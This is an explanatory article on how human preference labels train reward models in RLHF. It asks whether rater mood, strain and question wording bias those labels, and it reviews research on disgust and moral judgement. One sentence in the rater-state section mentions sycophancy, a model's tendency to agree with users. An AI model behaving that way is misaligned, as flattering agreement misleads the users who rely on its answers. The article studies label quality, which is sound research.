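# How incidental emotion and framing affect the human preference labels used to train reward models

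## How human judgements become a reward, and what incidental emotion and framing mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines it as learning from people "instead of relying on an engineered reward function". Developers use it where they cannot write down a formula for what they want. For example, nobody can state in code what makes one letter of apology better than another, but most people can read two and choose between them. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), most companies that provide language models depend heavily on RLHF and disclose little about how they use it.

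Raters have moods, get tired, and answer questions that someone else worded. If a disgusting item makes a rater judge the next one more harshly, or if asking "which is safer?" leads to different choices than asking "which is less harmful?", the model learns partly from something that isn't in the responses.

### One label, from the screen to the model

A user asks a language model how to stop his flatmate from stealing his food, and a rater compares two responses. Response 1 suggests talking to the flatmate and, if that fails, using a box with a lock. Response 2 suggests leaving out a sandwich with something rotten in it. The rater picks Response 1. Her recorded judgement is a preference label. Because it records which of two responses to the same prompt she judged better, it is also a pairwise comparison.

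Developers collect tens of thousands of such labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) reports that OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose recipe much later work copied. The developers then train a reward model, which is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer on top. This layer takes the model's internal state at the end of a response and outputs a single score. Because the raters supplied choices rather than scores, training needs a rule connecting the two so that it can find scores that make the recorded choices probable.

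The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r1 and r2 are the scores of the two responses, the probability p that a rater prefers Response 1 is

p = 1/(1 + exp(-(r1 - r2)))

This is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. It equals 0.5 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as r1 rises further above the other score. Suppose the reward model gives Response 1 a score of 1.5 and Response 2 a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, so p = 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 0.73, which means about 73 raters in 100 should choose Response 1.

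Each label then adjusts the scores slightly. The training loss for a label is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice. At a gap of 1 in favour of Response 1, the loss is 0.31 if she chose Response 1 and 1.31 if she chose Response 2. Training reduces the loss by moving the gap in the direction of her choice, and it moves the gap further when the model gave that choice a lower probability. Here, a label for Response 2 moves the gap about 2.7 times as far as a label for Response 1. The changes cancel out when 73 labels in 100 favour Response 1, so the scores come to match the shares of the vote.

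The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Adding 10 to both does not change p, so a mood that lowered a rater's opinion of both responses equally would not change her choice between them.

In the last stage the language model writes responses to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. No rater looks at these responses. Since the reward model is only a proxy for what people prefer, a language model that chases its scores without limit ends up with text that scores well and serves nobody. Developers therefore subtract a penalty and maximise

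average score - β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities for its responses have moved from those of the starting model. The larger β is, the closer training keeps the new model to the starting one, even when moving further would increase reward. Some teams train without a separate reward model. Direct Preference Optimization, a 2023 method, adjusts the language model directly on the pairs, so a slant in the labels can affect that model too.

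### Label formats

In the simplest format, the rater chooses between two responses. Anthropic's 2022 Helpful and Harmless dataset has this form, with one chosen and one rejected response for each prompt. The raters had used an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, but Lambert notes that Anthropic reduced these ratings to a binary signal for training. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) describes this reduction as common, because binary pairs are easy to optimise on.

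A graded choice records how strong a preference is. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, an NVIDIA dataset of over 40,000 items, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave raters six options, in which either response could be "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other. Raters could not choose a tie, but they could mark both responses as invalid. Three to five people labelled each item independently and justified their choice in a sentence or two. The team kept the three labels that agreed most, discarded items on which even those three differed widely, and averaged the three labels for each remaining item. Opposing "slightly better" labels can average to zero, and the team left items with a zero average out of reward model training.

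With an absolute rating, the rater scores one response on its own. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had 1,500 people from 75 countries hold conversations with language models and rate each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the position as a number from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that participants would not anchor on their earlier scores. Researchers can convert ratings into rankings but not the reverse, because scores of 80 and 70 yield the same order as scores of 30 and 20. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that using a slider takes more thought than choosing between responses, which adds noise, and that two people may mean different things by a score of 70.

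The format also governs how much of a change in the rater's judgement ever reaches the record.

### What human labels are still for

Much of the field now uses language models to do the rater's job. In AI feedback, a model reads both responses and picks the better one, sometimes using a written list of principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a human-labelled example costs about $1.30 and a synthetic one costs one to two cents, including the cost of generating the conversation. When equal sums were spent on each, up to $1,000, human data never gave better results. With $13,000 spent on human data, helpfulness exceeded the best synthetic result for two of three base models, but summarisation still fell short. However, an AI judge decided which outputs were better, which may have favoured models trained on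 AI labels.

Developers still pay people for feedback. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, reports that training now often includes synthetic data written from model specifications or constitutions, and that human feedback "continues to play a central role". Wang and colleagues point out that some work can't be checked automatically. A program can verify a proof or run code, but it can't verify that a story is engaging. They also observe that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists in 2025, even though they already had the strongest models. In the September 2026 version of his book, Lambert advises newcomers to begin with AI feedback and expects larger operations to add human data later, though he grants that nobody outside the labs knows how they balance the two.

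His rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias" while synthetic data is the reverse. Individual human labels vary, but their errors mostly average out. If moods or wordings push many raters in the same direction, human data is no longer low-bias, which removes one of the main reasons to pay more for it.

### Incidental and integral emotion

An incidental emotion is a feeling that comes from something unrelated to what a person is judging, whereas an integral emotion comes from the thing they are judging.

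In the stolen food example, suppose the rater is still queasy from her previous item, a long and detailed question about maggots in a wound. That disgust is incidental to the new item. If she instead starts the item calm and feels disgust on reading about the rotten sandwich, her disgust is integral, and it may be a good reason to mark Response 2 down. A developer who does not want a model to recommend poisoning flatmates wants the label to reflect that reaction. The queasiness from the maggots carries no information about either response. Yet the rater may find the two feelings hard to tell apart, and both cases are recorded the same way, as a preference for Response 1.

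Emotion is sometimes integral to an item but incidental to the comparison between its responses. If the maggot question is the item being judged and both responses offer sober medical advice, the disgust comes from the prompt and not from either response. Experimenters can avoid this ambiguity by using something clearly unrelated, such as a film clip, to produce the feeling before the judging starts.

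In paid annotation the feeling could arrive by at least two routes, which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, set apart. Workers may rotate between safety labelling, where they sort violent or abusive material, and preference labelling, and bring the strain of one into the other. Or the preference work may itself contain prompts about self-harm or abuse. The authors are concerned with rater state in general, meaning a rater's mood, attention and fatigue at the time of labelling, as opposed to lasting traits or values. They write the Bradley-Terry model with the state s inside it:

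p(s) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r1(s) - r2(s))))

Standard training has no variable s for the rater's state, so it fits one pair of scores to whatever mixture of states the raters were in. Their paper concerns preference labelling directly, but it offers only a hypothesis and a plan for testing it. The evidence of strain it cites comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, related work done under similar contracts. Nobody has yet measured the mood of preference raters on the scale needed to support the argument.

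### Framing the question, the instructions and the item

Framing is a difference in wording or presentation that leaves the substance of the question or the options unchanged. It can enter preference labelling at three points.

The wording of the question is the most obvious source of framing. "Which response is more helpful?" and "Which response is less helpful?" ask for the same comparison, so a consistent rater who picks Response 1 for one must pick Response 2 for the other. If the pattern of answers doesn't flip, the wording has affected it.

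Framing can enter through the instructions in the guidelines that raters study before they begin. "Prefer the response that protects the user's privacy" and "reject the response that exposes the user's privacy" are nearly the same rule, framed first as something to gain and then as something to avoid. Many other differences between guidelines change what counts as a good response, so they are not framing. For example, Wang and colleagues told raters of programming items to check whether the code had enough comments, and told raters of multilingual items to penalise answers in the wrong language. Raters who label differently because they follow such instructions are doing what the developer asked.

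The way an item is presented can also change while its content stays the same. For example, a prompt can say that 90 in 100 patients survive an operation or that 10 in 100 die, with the same two responses below it. Swapping the left and right positions of the responses also changes only the presentation. Presentation is harder to separate from content when the responses themselves are worded differently, because wording is part of what raters judge. A response that gives a frightened patient the survival figure may be the better one, so a rater who prefers it has not obviously made a mistake.

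### How large a shift, and in which direction

Psychologists usually report such effects as an effect size d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. If calm raters give a response 60 out of 100 on average, disgusted raters give it 56, and the standard deviation is 20, then d = 4/20 = 0.2, which is small by convention. If the scores also follow a bell curve, a random calm rater will score the response higher than a random disgusted rater about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With a standard deviation of 10, the same four-point difference would give d = 0.4. Because d measures a shift relative to the ordinary disagreement among people, researchers have to convert it back into points or percentages to tell how the shift would affect a set of labels.

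The pattern of an error matters as well as its size. Random error consists of slips and guesses that fall on either side with no pattern. If raters are truly split 50 to 50 over a pair of responses, the observed share will typically miss by about 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 independent labels, and by about half a point with 10,000. When raters do prefer one response, random error makes their preference look weaker. For example, if one label in ten flips by accident, a true majority of 70% shows up as 66%. But random error does not reverse the majority unless more than half of the labels flip.

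A directional shift is an error that consistently favours one side. If lingering disgust raised the share of labels favouring the sterner response from 50% to about 53%, collecting a million labels instead of 1,000 would only measure the wrong figure more precisely. The quality checks that catch careless raters do not help much either, since they flag people who disagree with their colleagues. As Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out, raters who work the same shifts on the same material may shift in the same direction, in which case they would agree with each other and pass the check.

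## Three views of what a rater's label records

Raters whose judgements drift in the same direction can pass every agreement check, but this matters only if such drift occurs. Researchers disagree about whether it does, partly because they disagree about what a label records. On the rater-state view, a label records the rater's mood and fatigue as well as her judgement of the responses. On the sceptical view, these influences are too weak to matter by the time a reward model is trained on the labels. On the constructed-preference view, the rater often has no settled preference for a mood to disturb, and forms one while answering.

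These views rest on different evidence. The rater-state view concerns preference labelling directly but has no data from raters yet. Sceptics draw mainly on moral psychology studies, in which participants typically read short stories about wrongdoing. The constructed-preference view combines theory from survey research with existing ratings of AI responses and of potentially harmful prompts.

### The rater's state as part of the label

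Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use three terms to build their hypothesis. A rater state shift is a lasting, systematic change in a rater's state that her working conditions help cause. It becomes a rater state confound when it affects the label, so that the label reflects her state instead of a stable judgement of the responses. Correlated rater state bias is their term for such confounds when they correlate across raters.

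Suppose a rater spends three weeks comparing responses to people in crisis, and by the end she starts work tense and low. This change in her mood is a rater state shift. It is a confound only if it changes her choices, for example if she now picks the more comforting of two responses that she would have called a toss-up in the first week. If forty colleagues on the same queue have started to lean the same way, the bias is correlated.

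If strain pushes raters' choices one way more often than the other, it shifts the average label even when each rater's state is independent of her colleagues'. Correlation between raters adds a further problem, because a thousand correlated labels contain less information than a thousand independent ones.

Earlier research on biased labels mostly concerns raters' beliefs, identities and backgrounds. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk ask whether the same person judges differently under different working conditions. They distinguish their hypothesis from sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user, which raters encourage when they prefer responses that match the user's opinions. A strained rater might favour a comforting response even when the user has expressed no opinion.

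### How a mood could enter a judgement

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk rely on a theory from social psychology to explain why a low mood might affect someone's opinion of a paragraph of text. Schwarz (2010) argues in *Feelings-as-Information Theory* that people use their feelings as evidence about whatever they are attending to, as if asking themselves "How do I feel about this?" This works well when what they are judging caused the feeling. But people are "more sensitive to their feelings than to where their feelings come from", so they readily mistake an incidental feeling for a reaction to what they are judging.

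In a 1983 experiment, Schwarz and Gerald Clore put people in a happy or sad mood by having them describe a happy or sad event. The participants sat in an odd little room, and the experimenters told some that it might make them feel depressed and others that it might make them feel elated. Sad participants who could blame the room were about as satisfied with their lives as people whose mood hadn't been altered. Sad participants who had been told the room might elate them gave especially low ratings. Sad memories alone can't explain this difference, since both groups had just recalled one. Their ratings depended on whether they took the sadness as evidence about their lives. Among happy participants, what they were told about the room made no such difference.

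In a second study, people who took a phone call on a rainy day reported lower life satisfaction than people who took one on a sunny day, unless the caller first asked about the weather.

Later replications with larger samples mostly found no significant effect of mood on life satisfaction, and the effects that did appear were much smaller than in the original studies. One objection to these replications is that people who face many questions may attribute their mood to an earlier one. On Data Colada, a blog about research methods, researchers who had replicated the weather study granted that this makes sense, but pointed out that the original participants had also been making judgements all day before the phone call. If the objection is right, a paid rater on her two-hundredth item may also no longer connect her mood with the text in front of her.

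According to Schwarz, people rely on their feelings more when they are under time pressure or have little motivation to think hard, and less when they know the subject well. Feelings also have more influence when people choose for themselves than for others, and when they judge how enjoyable something is rather than how useful. A tired rater rushing through unfamiliar material should therefore be more influenced by her mood than a programmer checking code. But raters often judge how useful a response would be to somebody else, which should weaken the influence.

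The effect of a mood also depends on the question a person is answering. In one experiment that Schwarz describes, happy and sad participants listed the names of birds. When the researchers asked whether they were satisfied with what they had accomplished, happy people concluded they had done enough and stopped, while sad people carried on. When the researchers asked whether they were enjoying the task, the pattern reversed. So to predict which way a mood will push a label, we also need to know what the rater thinks she is deciding.

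### Why strain would favour one response over another

A gloomy mood that lowers a rater's opinion of both responses equally doesn't change her choice. The hypothesis holds only if the mood changes her opinion of one response more than the other.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk draw on attachment theory, which concerns how people seek closeness and safety when they are distressed. They propose that raters under sustained strain come to prefer responses that acknowledge the user's feelings at once, validate them unconditionally, mirror the emotion, and dwell on it at length before offering practical help. They call this pattern "survival level emotional authenticity".

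For example, suppose a user writes that her mother has died and she can't get out of bed. One response tells her over three paragraphs that of course she can't, that her grief makes complete sense and that she doesn't have to do anything today. The other offers a sentence of sympathy, then suggests eating something, calling a friend and seeing a doctor if things don't improve. On this hypothesis, strain makes a rater more likely to choose the first response, whether or not it would help the user more.

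The authors make five predictions, each set against a simpler account on which training just makes models warmer across the board:

1. The longer a rater's exposure to distressing content, the more she prefers unconditional validation. On the simpler account, her preferences stay the same over time.
2. The pattern is strongest in models' answers to prompts about trauma, loneliness and attachment, and weakest in answers to neutral factual questions.
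3. Models whose raters came from different populations and worked under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts and converge on neutral ones.
4. When a user is in distress, affected models offer more validation for each piece of redirection towards coping strategies or outside help.
5. On borderline safety prompts, such as a user's hint at suicidal thoughts, affected models lean towards supportive engagement rather than a formulaic refusal.

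Only the first prediction is about raters, and testing it requires individual rating histories that developers keep private. The other four are about what models write. The paper acknowledges that a model's emotional style could also come from a company's decision to make it emotionally engaging, or from a system prompt that changed its tone. The proposed pilot study would compare three training stages of Tülu 3, an openly available model. It would show whether the paper's measures of emotional style are reliable, but could not trace that style back to raters. The paper says the hypothesis would be weaker if labels stayed stable over time after accounting for prompt topic, model version and guideline changes.

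Feelings-as-information theory supports the hypothesis only in part. Schwarz holds that moods are easier to misread than emotions, because an emotion usually has an obvious cause and a mood often doesn't. A rater disgusted by a question about maggots knows why she feels that way, but after three weeks on a crisis queue she may not know why everything seems a bit hopeless. This favours Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's view, and it means a weak result for disgust in the laboratory wouldn't rule out an effect of lasting strain.

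However, Schwarz also expects a change in feeling to influence judgement more than a stable state does, though he notes that few experiments have tested this directly. If he is right, strain that lasts for months might come to have little effect on a rater's labels. A rater who knows that her job is upsetting may also attribute her mood to the job and discount that mood, or overcorrect and err in the other direction. Low moods also tend to make people attend more closely to detail, which could improve some of her labels.

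Some experiments support the idea that unrelated feelings affect moral judgement. Schnall, Haidt, Clore and Jordan, in *Disgust as embodied moral judgment*, reported harsher judgements from people exposed to a bad smell or a filthy room. Van Dijke, van Houwelingen and colleagues used feelings-as-information theory to predict that disgust would affect judgements of psychologically distant wrongs, such as a politician's corruption, more than near ones, such as a spouse's cheating, and they report that incidental disgust followed this pattern. A rater mostly reads about strangers' problems, so if the finding holds, incidental disgust would influence her judgements more than if she knew the people involved.

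### The sceptical case

The sceptical view consists of three claims, though few people hold all of them. The first is that emotion may not drive moral judgement, the second is that emotion changes a judgement's severity more than its direction, and the third is that any remaining error averages out.

The doubt about emotion is part of a long dispute in moral psychology. Until about 1990 the field largely followed Lawrence Kohlberg, who saw moral judgement as mainly a product of reasoning. Jonathan Haidt and others then argued that quick, emotional intuitions come first and that people mostly reason afterwards to justify them. Emotion Researcher's *Four Unwarranted Assumptions about the Role of Emotion in Moral Judgment* places Haidt, Shaun Nichols and Jesse Prinz at one end of the debate and John Mikhail, Bryce Huebner, Susan Dwyer and Marc Hauser at the other. The latter group allows that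 emotion may accompany a moral judgement and move people to act on it, without helping to produce the judgement.

Sceptics can cite *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015), which pooled 50 experiments and estimated an effect of d = 0.11, or about 0.3% of the variation in judgements. Landy and Goodwin regard this estimate as an upper bound, but they warn that it can't settle the wider dispute because unmeasured feelings might still be driving people's judgements. That caveat matters less for preference labels, since a developer may be happy for raters to react emotionally to what they read. The concern is feelings from other sources, which are what the 50 experiments manipulated.

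The claim about severity comes from the philosopher Joshua May, who argued in *Does Disgust Influence Moral Judgment?* (2014) that no study had shown that disgust tends to change a verdict from "acceptable" to "wrong", even where it made ratings somewhat harsher. In *The Limits of Appealing to Disgust* (2018), May added that disgust is typically an effect of moral judgement and at best "slightly amplifies a moral belief one already has". If raters work the same way, a queasy rater might give the rotten sandwich response 15 out of 100 instead of 20 and still choose the other one. But May was writing about judgements of single acts, and when a rater compares two nearly tied responses, even a slight change in severity could decide between them.

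The claim about averaging has no obvious proponent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe it as the belief that existing methods already work well and that inconsistencies are minor deviations that average out at scale, but they name nobody who holds it. Lambert's rule of thumb that human data is high-noise and low-bias comes close. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk agree that the effects of raters' states behave like ordinary noise and shrink as labels accumulate, provided those states vary independently and scatter evenly around a stable preference. They also cite Rolnick and colleagues (2017) and Natarajan and colleagues (2013) for the finding that neural networks can often tolerate a good deal of random error in their labels. They disagree with the sceptics about whether raters' states do scatter evenly.

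The claims are stronger together because each covers some cases that the previous one does not. Suppose that strain does move choices towards the comforting response, but only 3 in 100, and that a fifth of the labels come from strained raters. The overall share of labels favouring that response then rises by 0.6 of a percentage point. Random error would hide a shift that small in 1,000 labels on an evenly split pair, but collecting more labels would reduce the error without reducing the shift.

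Like their opponents, the sceptics lack data from preference raters. May's work and Landy and Goodwin's both address a debate about human morality, not AI training. It is reasonable to infer that their conclusions apply to paid raters, but nobody has confirmed it.

### When there is no settled preference

So far both sides have assumed that the rater has a preference, which her mood either disturbs or leaves alone. Ghafouri and colleagues say standard practice assumes that each person has a preference between the responses, that the task captures it, and that combining many answers recovers the truth when people disagree. Researchers who want AI systems to reflect a plurality of values have already challenged the third assumption, arguing that disagreement may be legitimate. Ghafouri and colleagues challenge the first two.

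Part of their argument goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related on several issues. Many of them seemed to have no stable attitude to report. Later survey researchers called such answers non-attitudes and suggested that people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding an "I don't know" option can change a survey's results dramatically. Preference labelling often has no such option, and HelpSteer3-Preference did not even allow ties.

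Ghafouri and colleagues also draw on the psychologist Paul Slovic, who argued in 1995 that people often construct preferences when asked for them, using whatever considerations seem relevant at the time. A 1971 experiment by Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed that people may choose A over B but put a higher number on B. If people were using a fixed ranking, both methods should give the same order. The political scientist John Zaller made a related proposal about opinions. He suggested that people hold a mixture of considerations on a subject and answer by sampling from the salient ones.

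From this research Ghafouri and colleagues derive four types of response, which differ in how much they reveal about the rater's values.

A label records a non-attitude when the rater has no preference and answers because the task requires it, as she might when comparing "Hi, how can I help?" with "Hello, what can I do for you?" If she saw the same item a month later, she might well answer differently. The paper recommends excluding such labels or giving them less weight.

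A constructed preference contains some information. Suppose a user asks whether to get back together with his ex, and a response lists points on both sides. A rater may find the response balanced on Monday and evasive on Thursday. Both reactions are reasonable, and which one she has depends on what is on her mind or how the question is worded. On this view, developers should interpret these labels cautiously and improve the way they ask for them.

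A measurement artefact comes from a failure in the labelling process. A rater may have misunderstood the instructions or skimmed the response. Several raters may also have answered carefully but taken "helpful" to mean different things, such as informative, emotionally supportive or easy to act on. Showing the same raters the item again won't reveal that problem, because each will use the same meaning as before. The remedy is to fix the question or screen the raters.

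A genuine preference stays much the same over time and across equivalent wordings, fits the rater's related attitudes, and predicts what she would actually choose. It may be only partly formed, but developers hope to collect this kind of preference, and the paper supports using it for training.

Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that the first two types overlap strongly, and they separate them by asking whether the content gives anyone a plausible basis for a preference. This test relies heavily on the researcher's judgment. A rater who cares about warmth might have a firm opinion about greetings, and a researcher who doesn't share it could classify her answer as empty.

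Their taxonomy has no separate place for mood, but the account of constructed preferences can include it as one of the things that may be salient when the rater makes up her mind. To that extent, the constructed-preference view is compatible with the rater-state view. The two views differ over what would make a label better. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk think that strain can displace a stable judgement, so rest and support for raters might restore it. But if the rater never had a stable judgement, she will construct a different preference when well rested, and the developer will have no obvious reason to call that preference the true one.

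A developer might try to handle these inconsistencies by extending the Bradley-Terry model with separate parameters for each rater and each item. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such tools exist, but argue that the four types of inconsistency need different treatment and that a single noise model blurs them together. Suppose a rater picks Response 1 in 75% of the situations in which she sees a pair. That could be a weak preference that varies with legitimate considerations, which they would accept as training data. But she might also pick Response 1 whenever the question says "safer" and Response 2 whenever it says "less harmful", with the first wording on three-quarters of her items. A model fitted only to her choices treats both cases alike. They add that in one dataset the less consistent raters also judged content less harmful, so the inconsistency was not symmetric noise.

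A model that included the wording as a variable would separate the two cases, but only if someone had varied the wording and recorded it. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the more widely used datasets lack repeated items, alternative wordings or information about timing. Their argument therefore works better against noise models fitted to the data that developers have now than against noise models in principle.

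They also concede that many labelling tasks, particularly those with clear differences in quality, probably do rest on stable preferences. Comparing two concrete responses can be easier than answering an abstract political question. If one program runs and the other crashes, a rater's choice is unlikely to depend on her mood or on the wording of the question. They are concerned with judgements about matters such as political neutrality, harmfulness, emotional support and controversial advice. They leave open whether removing inconsistent labels would produce a better reward model.

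### Where the views part

The three views lead to different predictions on five questions. None of these authors addresses all five, so some of the predictions below are inferences from their arguments.

| Question | Rater-state view | Sceptical view | Constructed-preference view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does incidental emotion change moral judgement? | Yes, especially a lasting mood with no obvious source | Slightly at most | Yes where the person has no settled opinion, and little where she has one |
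| Does wording change preferences? | It can, because the question affects what a rater infers from her mood | Too little to matter across many labels | Often on value-laden or ambiguous items, rarely where one response is clearly better |
| What does the response scale do to a shift? | Choices change, because strain favours one kind of response | Scores move a little and choices rarely change | Choices and scores can disagree, because each format draws on different considerations |
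| Do laboratory findings hold for paid raters? | Effects grow with exposure, and raters share the same conditions | Effects are no larger than the small ones in the laboratory | Careful raters remain inconsistent on the same kinds of item |
| Does a shift survive averaging and reward model training? | Yes, if strain keeps pushing labels in one direction | No, because errors cancel out | Yes, if the same wording pushes many raters one way, while non-attitudes mostly add noise |

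Some findings would fit more than one view. If a rater sees the same pair twice and changes her answer, her state may have changed, she may have constructed a new preference, or she may have made a mistake. To tell these apart, researchers would need to know what else changed between the two occasions. On the rater-state view, her answers should drift as she sees more distressing material. On the constructed-preference view, the changes should occur mostly on value-laden items and depend on how the question is worded. If the changes are mistakes, they should show neither pattern.

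Asking raters how they feel before each item could suppress the effect that the question is meant to measure. Schwarz cites an experiment in which having people label their current feelings with specific emotion words removed the influence of those feelings on unrelated judgements. Recording what each rater had read, and for how long, would avoid this problem.

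## Whether passing disgust or mood changes moral judgement

Moral psychologists have run most of the experiments on whether unrelated feelings change judgement. In a typical experiment, they disgust some participants with a smell, a film or a drink, then ask all participants how wrong it was for a stranger to shoplift or to lie on a CV. None of these participants compared AI responses, so the results apply to preference labels only by analogy.

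### Three claims about disgust

Landy and Goodwin separate three easily confused claims about disgust and morality. The elicitation hypothesis is that wrongdoing makes people feel disgusted. The amplification hypothesis is that disgust from any source makes people condemn wrongdoing more harshly. The moralisation hypothesis is that disgust is enough to make a neutral act seem wrong.

The stolen food example can show all three. If the rater feels sick because a response recommends a rotten sandwich, the response has elicited her disgust. If she is still queasy from the maggot question and marks the sandwich response down more than she otherwise would, her disgust has amplified her judgement. If the queasiness makes her disapprove of buying a box with a lock, it has moralised something harmless. Elicitation involves integral emotion, so the worry about incidental emotion applies only to amplification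 and moralisation.

There is reasonable evidence for elicitation, the claim that moral violations cause disgust. After reading about a moral violation, people are more likely to complete REVOL_ING as "revolting" than as "revolving", and more likely to choose a cleaning product as a gift. Unfair offers in a money-splitting game produce the facial expression typical of disgust, although Edward Royzman and Robert Kurzban argue that people may make this face deliberately to signal disapproval. If disgust often accompanies wrongdoing, people might come to treat it as a sign of wrongdoing even when it has another cause. Amplification and moralisation both rely on some link of this kind.

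Psychologists chose disgust over anger because something like rotting meat can disgust people without anyone having misbehaved. Anger usually starts with the thought that somebody has done something wrong, so when angry people judge a stranger harshly, it is hard to tell whether the feeling or the thought influenced their judgement.

### The founding experiments

Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt published the earliest of these experiments in 2005. They hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read an ordinary word, either "take" or "often". The participants then read short stories about wrongdoing, half of which contained their trigger word, and rated the same behaviour as more immoral when the word was there. In the second experiment, hypnotic disgust also made people judge a neutral act more harshly, with a larger effect (d = 0.81) than for wrongdoing (d = 0.25).

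In 2008, Schnall, Haidt, Clore and Jordan reported four experiments that induced disgust without hypnosis. They released a novelty "fart spray" near some participants, sat others at a filthy desk, asked a third group to write about a disgusting experience, and showed a fourth a scene from the film *Trainspotting* in which a drug addict searches a revolting toilet for his drugs. The spray made moral judgements harsher overall. The desk, the writing task and the film did so only among people who scored high on "private body consciousness", a tendency to notice one's own bodily sensations.

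In 2011 Kendall Eskine, Natalie Kacinik and Jesse Prinz gave 57 people a drink of water, sweet fruit punch or Swedish Bitters, a herbal digestive that most people find foul. Participants believed the study was about arm movements. They rated six stories for wrongness from 0 to 100, including one about a man who eats his dead dog and another about a politician who takes bribes. The researchers excluded three people who guessed the hypothesis. Among the other 54, those who drank the bitters gave ratings about 17 points higher than those who drank water (d = 1.09).

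Landy and Goodwin later converted all these results to a common measure, pooling the control groups where an experiment had more than one.

| Experiment | Source of disgust | Participants | Effect on moral judgement (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheatley and Haidt, first | Hypnotic trigger word | 45 | 0.53 |
| Wheatley and Haidt, second | Hypnotic trigger word | 63 | 0.25 |
| Schnall and colleagues, first | Foul smell | 120 | 0.75 |
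| Schnall and colleagues, second | Filthy desk | 43 | 0.13 |
| Schnall and colleagues, third | Writing about a disgusting experience | 69 | 0.04 |
| Schnall and colleagues, fourth | Film clip | 133 | 0.27 |
| Schnall and colleagues, pilot | Arm in a gooey substance | 43 | -0.12 |
| Eskine and colleagues | Bitter drink | 54 | 1.16 |

The experiments are small and the effects vary widely. Only 15 people in Eskine's experiment had the bitter drink. In a group that size, a modest effect will usually miss statistical significance, and if it reaches significance, the estimate will probably be too high.

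Schnall and colleagues suggested that the goo failed because it was too obviously disgusting, so participants blamed it for their feelings and discounted those feelings when making moral judgements. This agrees with Schwarz's theory, but Landy and Goodwin point out that almost any failed experiment could be explained the same way. Unless someone specifies in advance how much disgust is too much, no result could count against the claim that disgust amplifies moral judgement.

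### What fifty experiments show together

To estimate the average effect, Landy and Goodwin searched four databases, wrote to researchers who had published on the topic and asked for unpublished results on several mailing lists. They found 31 published and 19 unpublished experiments on amplification. The average effect, giving more weight to experiments with more precise results, was d = 0.11 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.19).

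The published experiments found an average effect of 0.17. The unpublished ones averaged 0.03, with an interval from -0.09 to 0.16. The difference between the two fell just short of significance (p = 0.09). Most of the unpublished experiments included checks that the procedure did disgust people, so weak procedures probably don't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that researchers and journals prefer positive results.

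Landy and Goodwin then corrected the published average with a method called trim-and-fill, which starts from a plot of each experiment's effect against its precision. Large experiments should cluster near the true effect while small ones scatter widely on both sides, so the plot should look like a funnel. If small experiments with weak or negative results go unpublished, one side of the funnel will be thin. Trim-and-fill temporarily removes the unmatched small experiments from the crowded side to find the centre, then puts them back and adds invented mirror images of them on the other side. Here it added ten invented experiments to the 31 published ones. The corrected average was d = -0.01, with an interval from -0.12 to 0.10.

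That figure depends on the funnel plot being lopsided because results are missing. Small experiments can also produce bigger effects for legitimate reasons, for example if their procedures are more intense than a large study could manage. On the other hand, critics writing on Data Colada had objected that trim-and-fill tends to correct too little, so Landy and Goodwin used a version that corrects more strongly. The unpublished experiments are more persuasive because they also average close to zero and their results were measured rather than imputed.

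A few unusual experiments also raise the average. The two largest effects come from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Disgusted players rejected more unfair offers. Without the three experiments that used such games, the average falls to 0.08. In one of these experiments, disgust made no difference when players thought a computer program had made the offer, which may be relevant to people who judge a machine's output.

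### When the effect is larger, and why it may be overstated

Disgust could have a real effect under some conditions even if the average effect is near zero. The 50 results varied more than chance would explain, so Landy and Goodwin compared different ways of producing disgust. Tastes and smells had the largest effect, at d = 0.37. Images, films and other visual methods averaged 0.13. Asking people to recall, imagine or read about something disgusting averaged 0.04, with an interval from -0.09 to 0.17. Preference raters mostly read, so their work most resembles this last method.

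The result for tastes and smells comes from a few experiments, including the bitter drink and the fart spray. When Landy and Goodwin repeated the comparison with one estimate per experiment, the difference between the methods was no longer significant.

They also tested whether disgust matters more for "purity" violations, such as incest or eating a pet, than for other wrongs, such as theft. Across all the experiments, the effect of disgust was almost the same for purity violations (0.10) as for other wrongs (0.11). Several researchers had previously reported a larger effect for purity violations. In one experiment, Angelika Seidel and Jesse Prinz found that the sound of vomiting made people harsher about purity violations, while an irritating noise that angered them made them harsher about harm and unfairness. If feelings do work this selectively, they could favour one response in a pair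 over the other, because the responses may offend in different ways.

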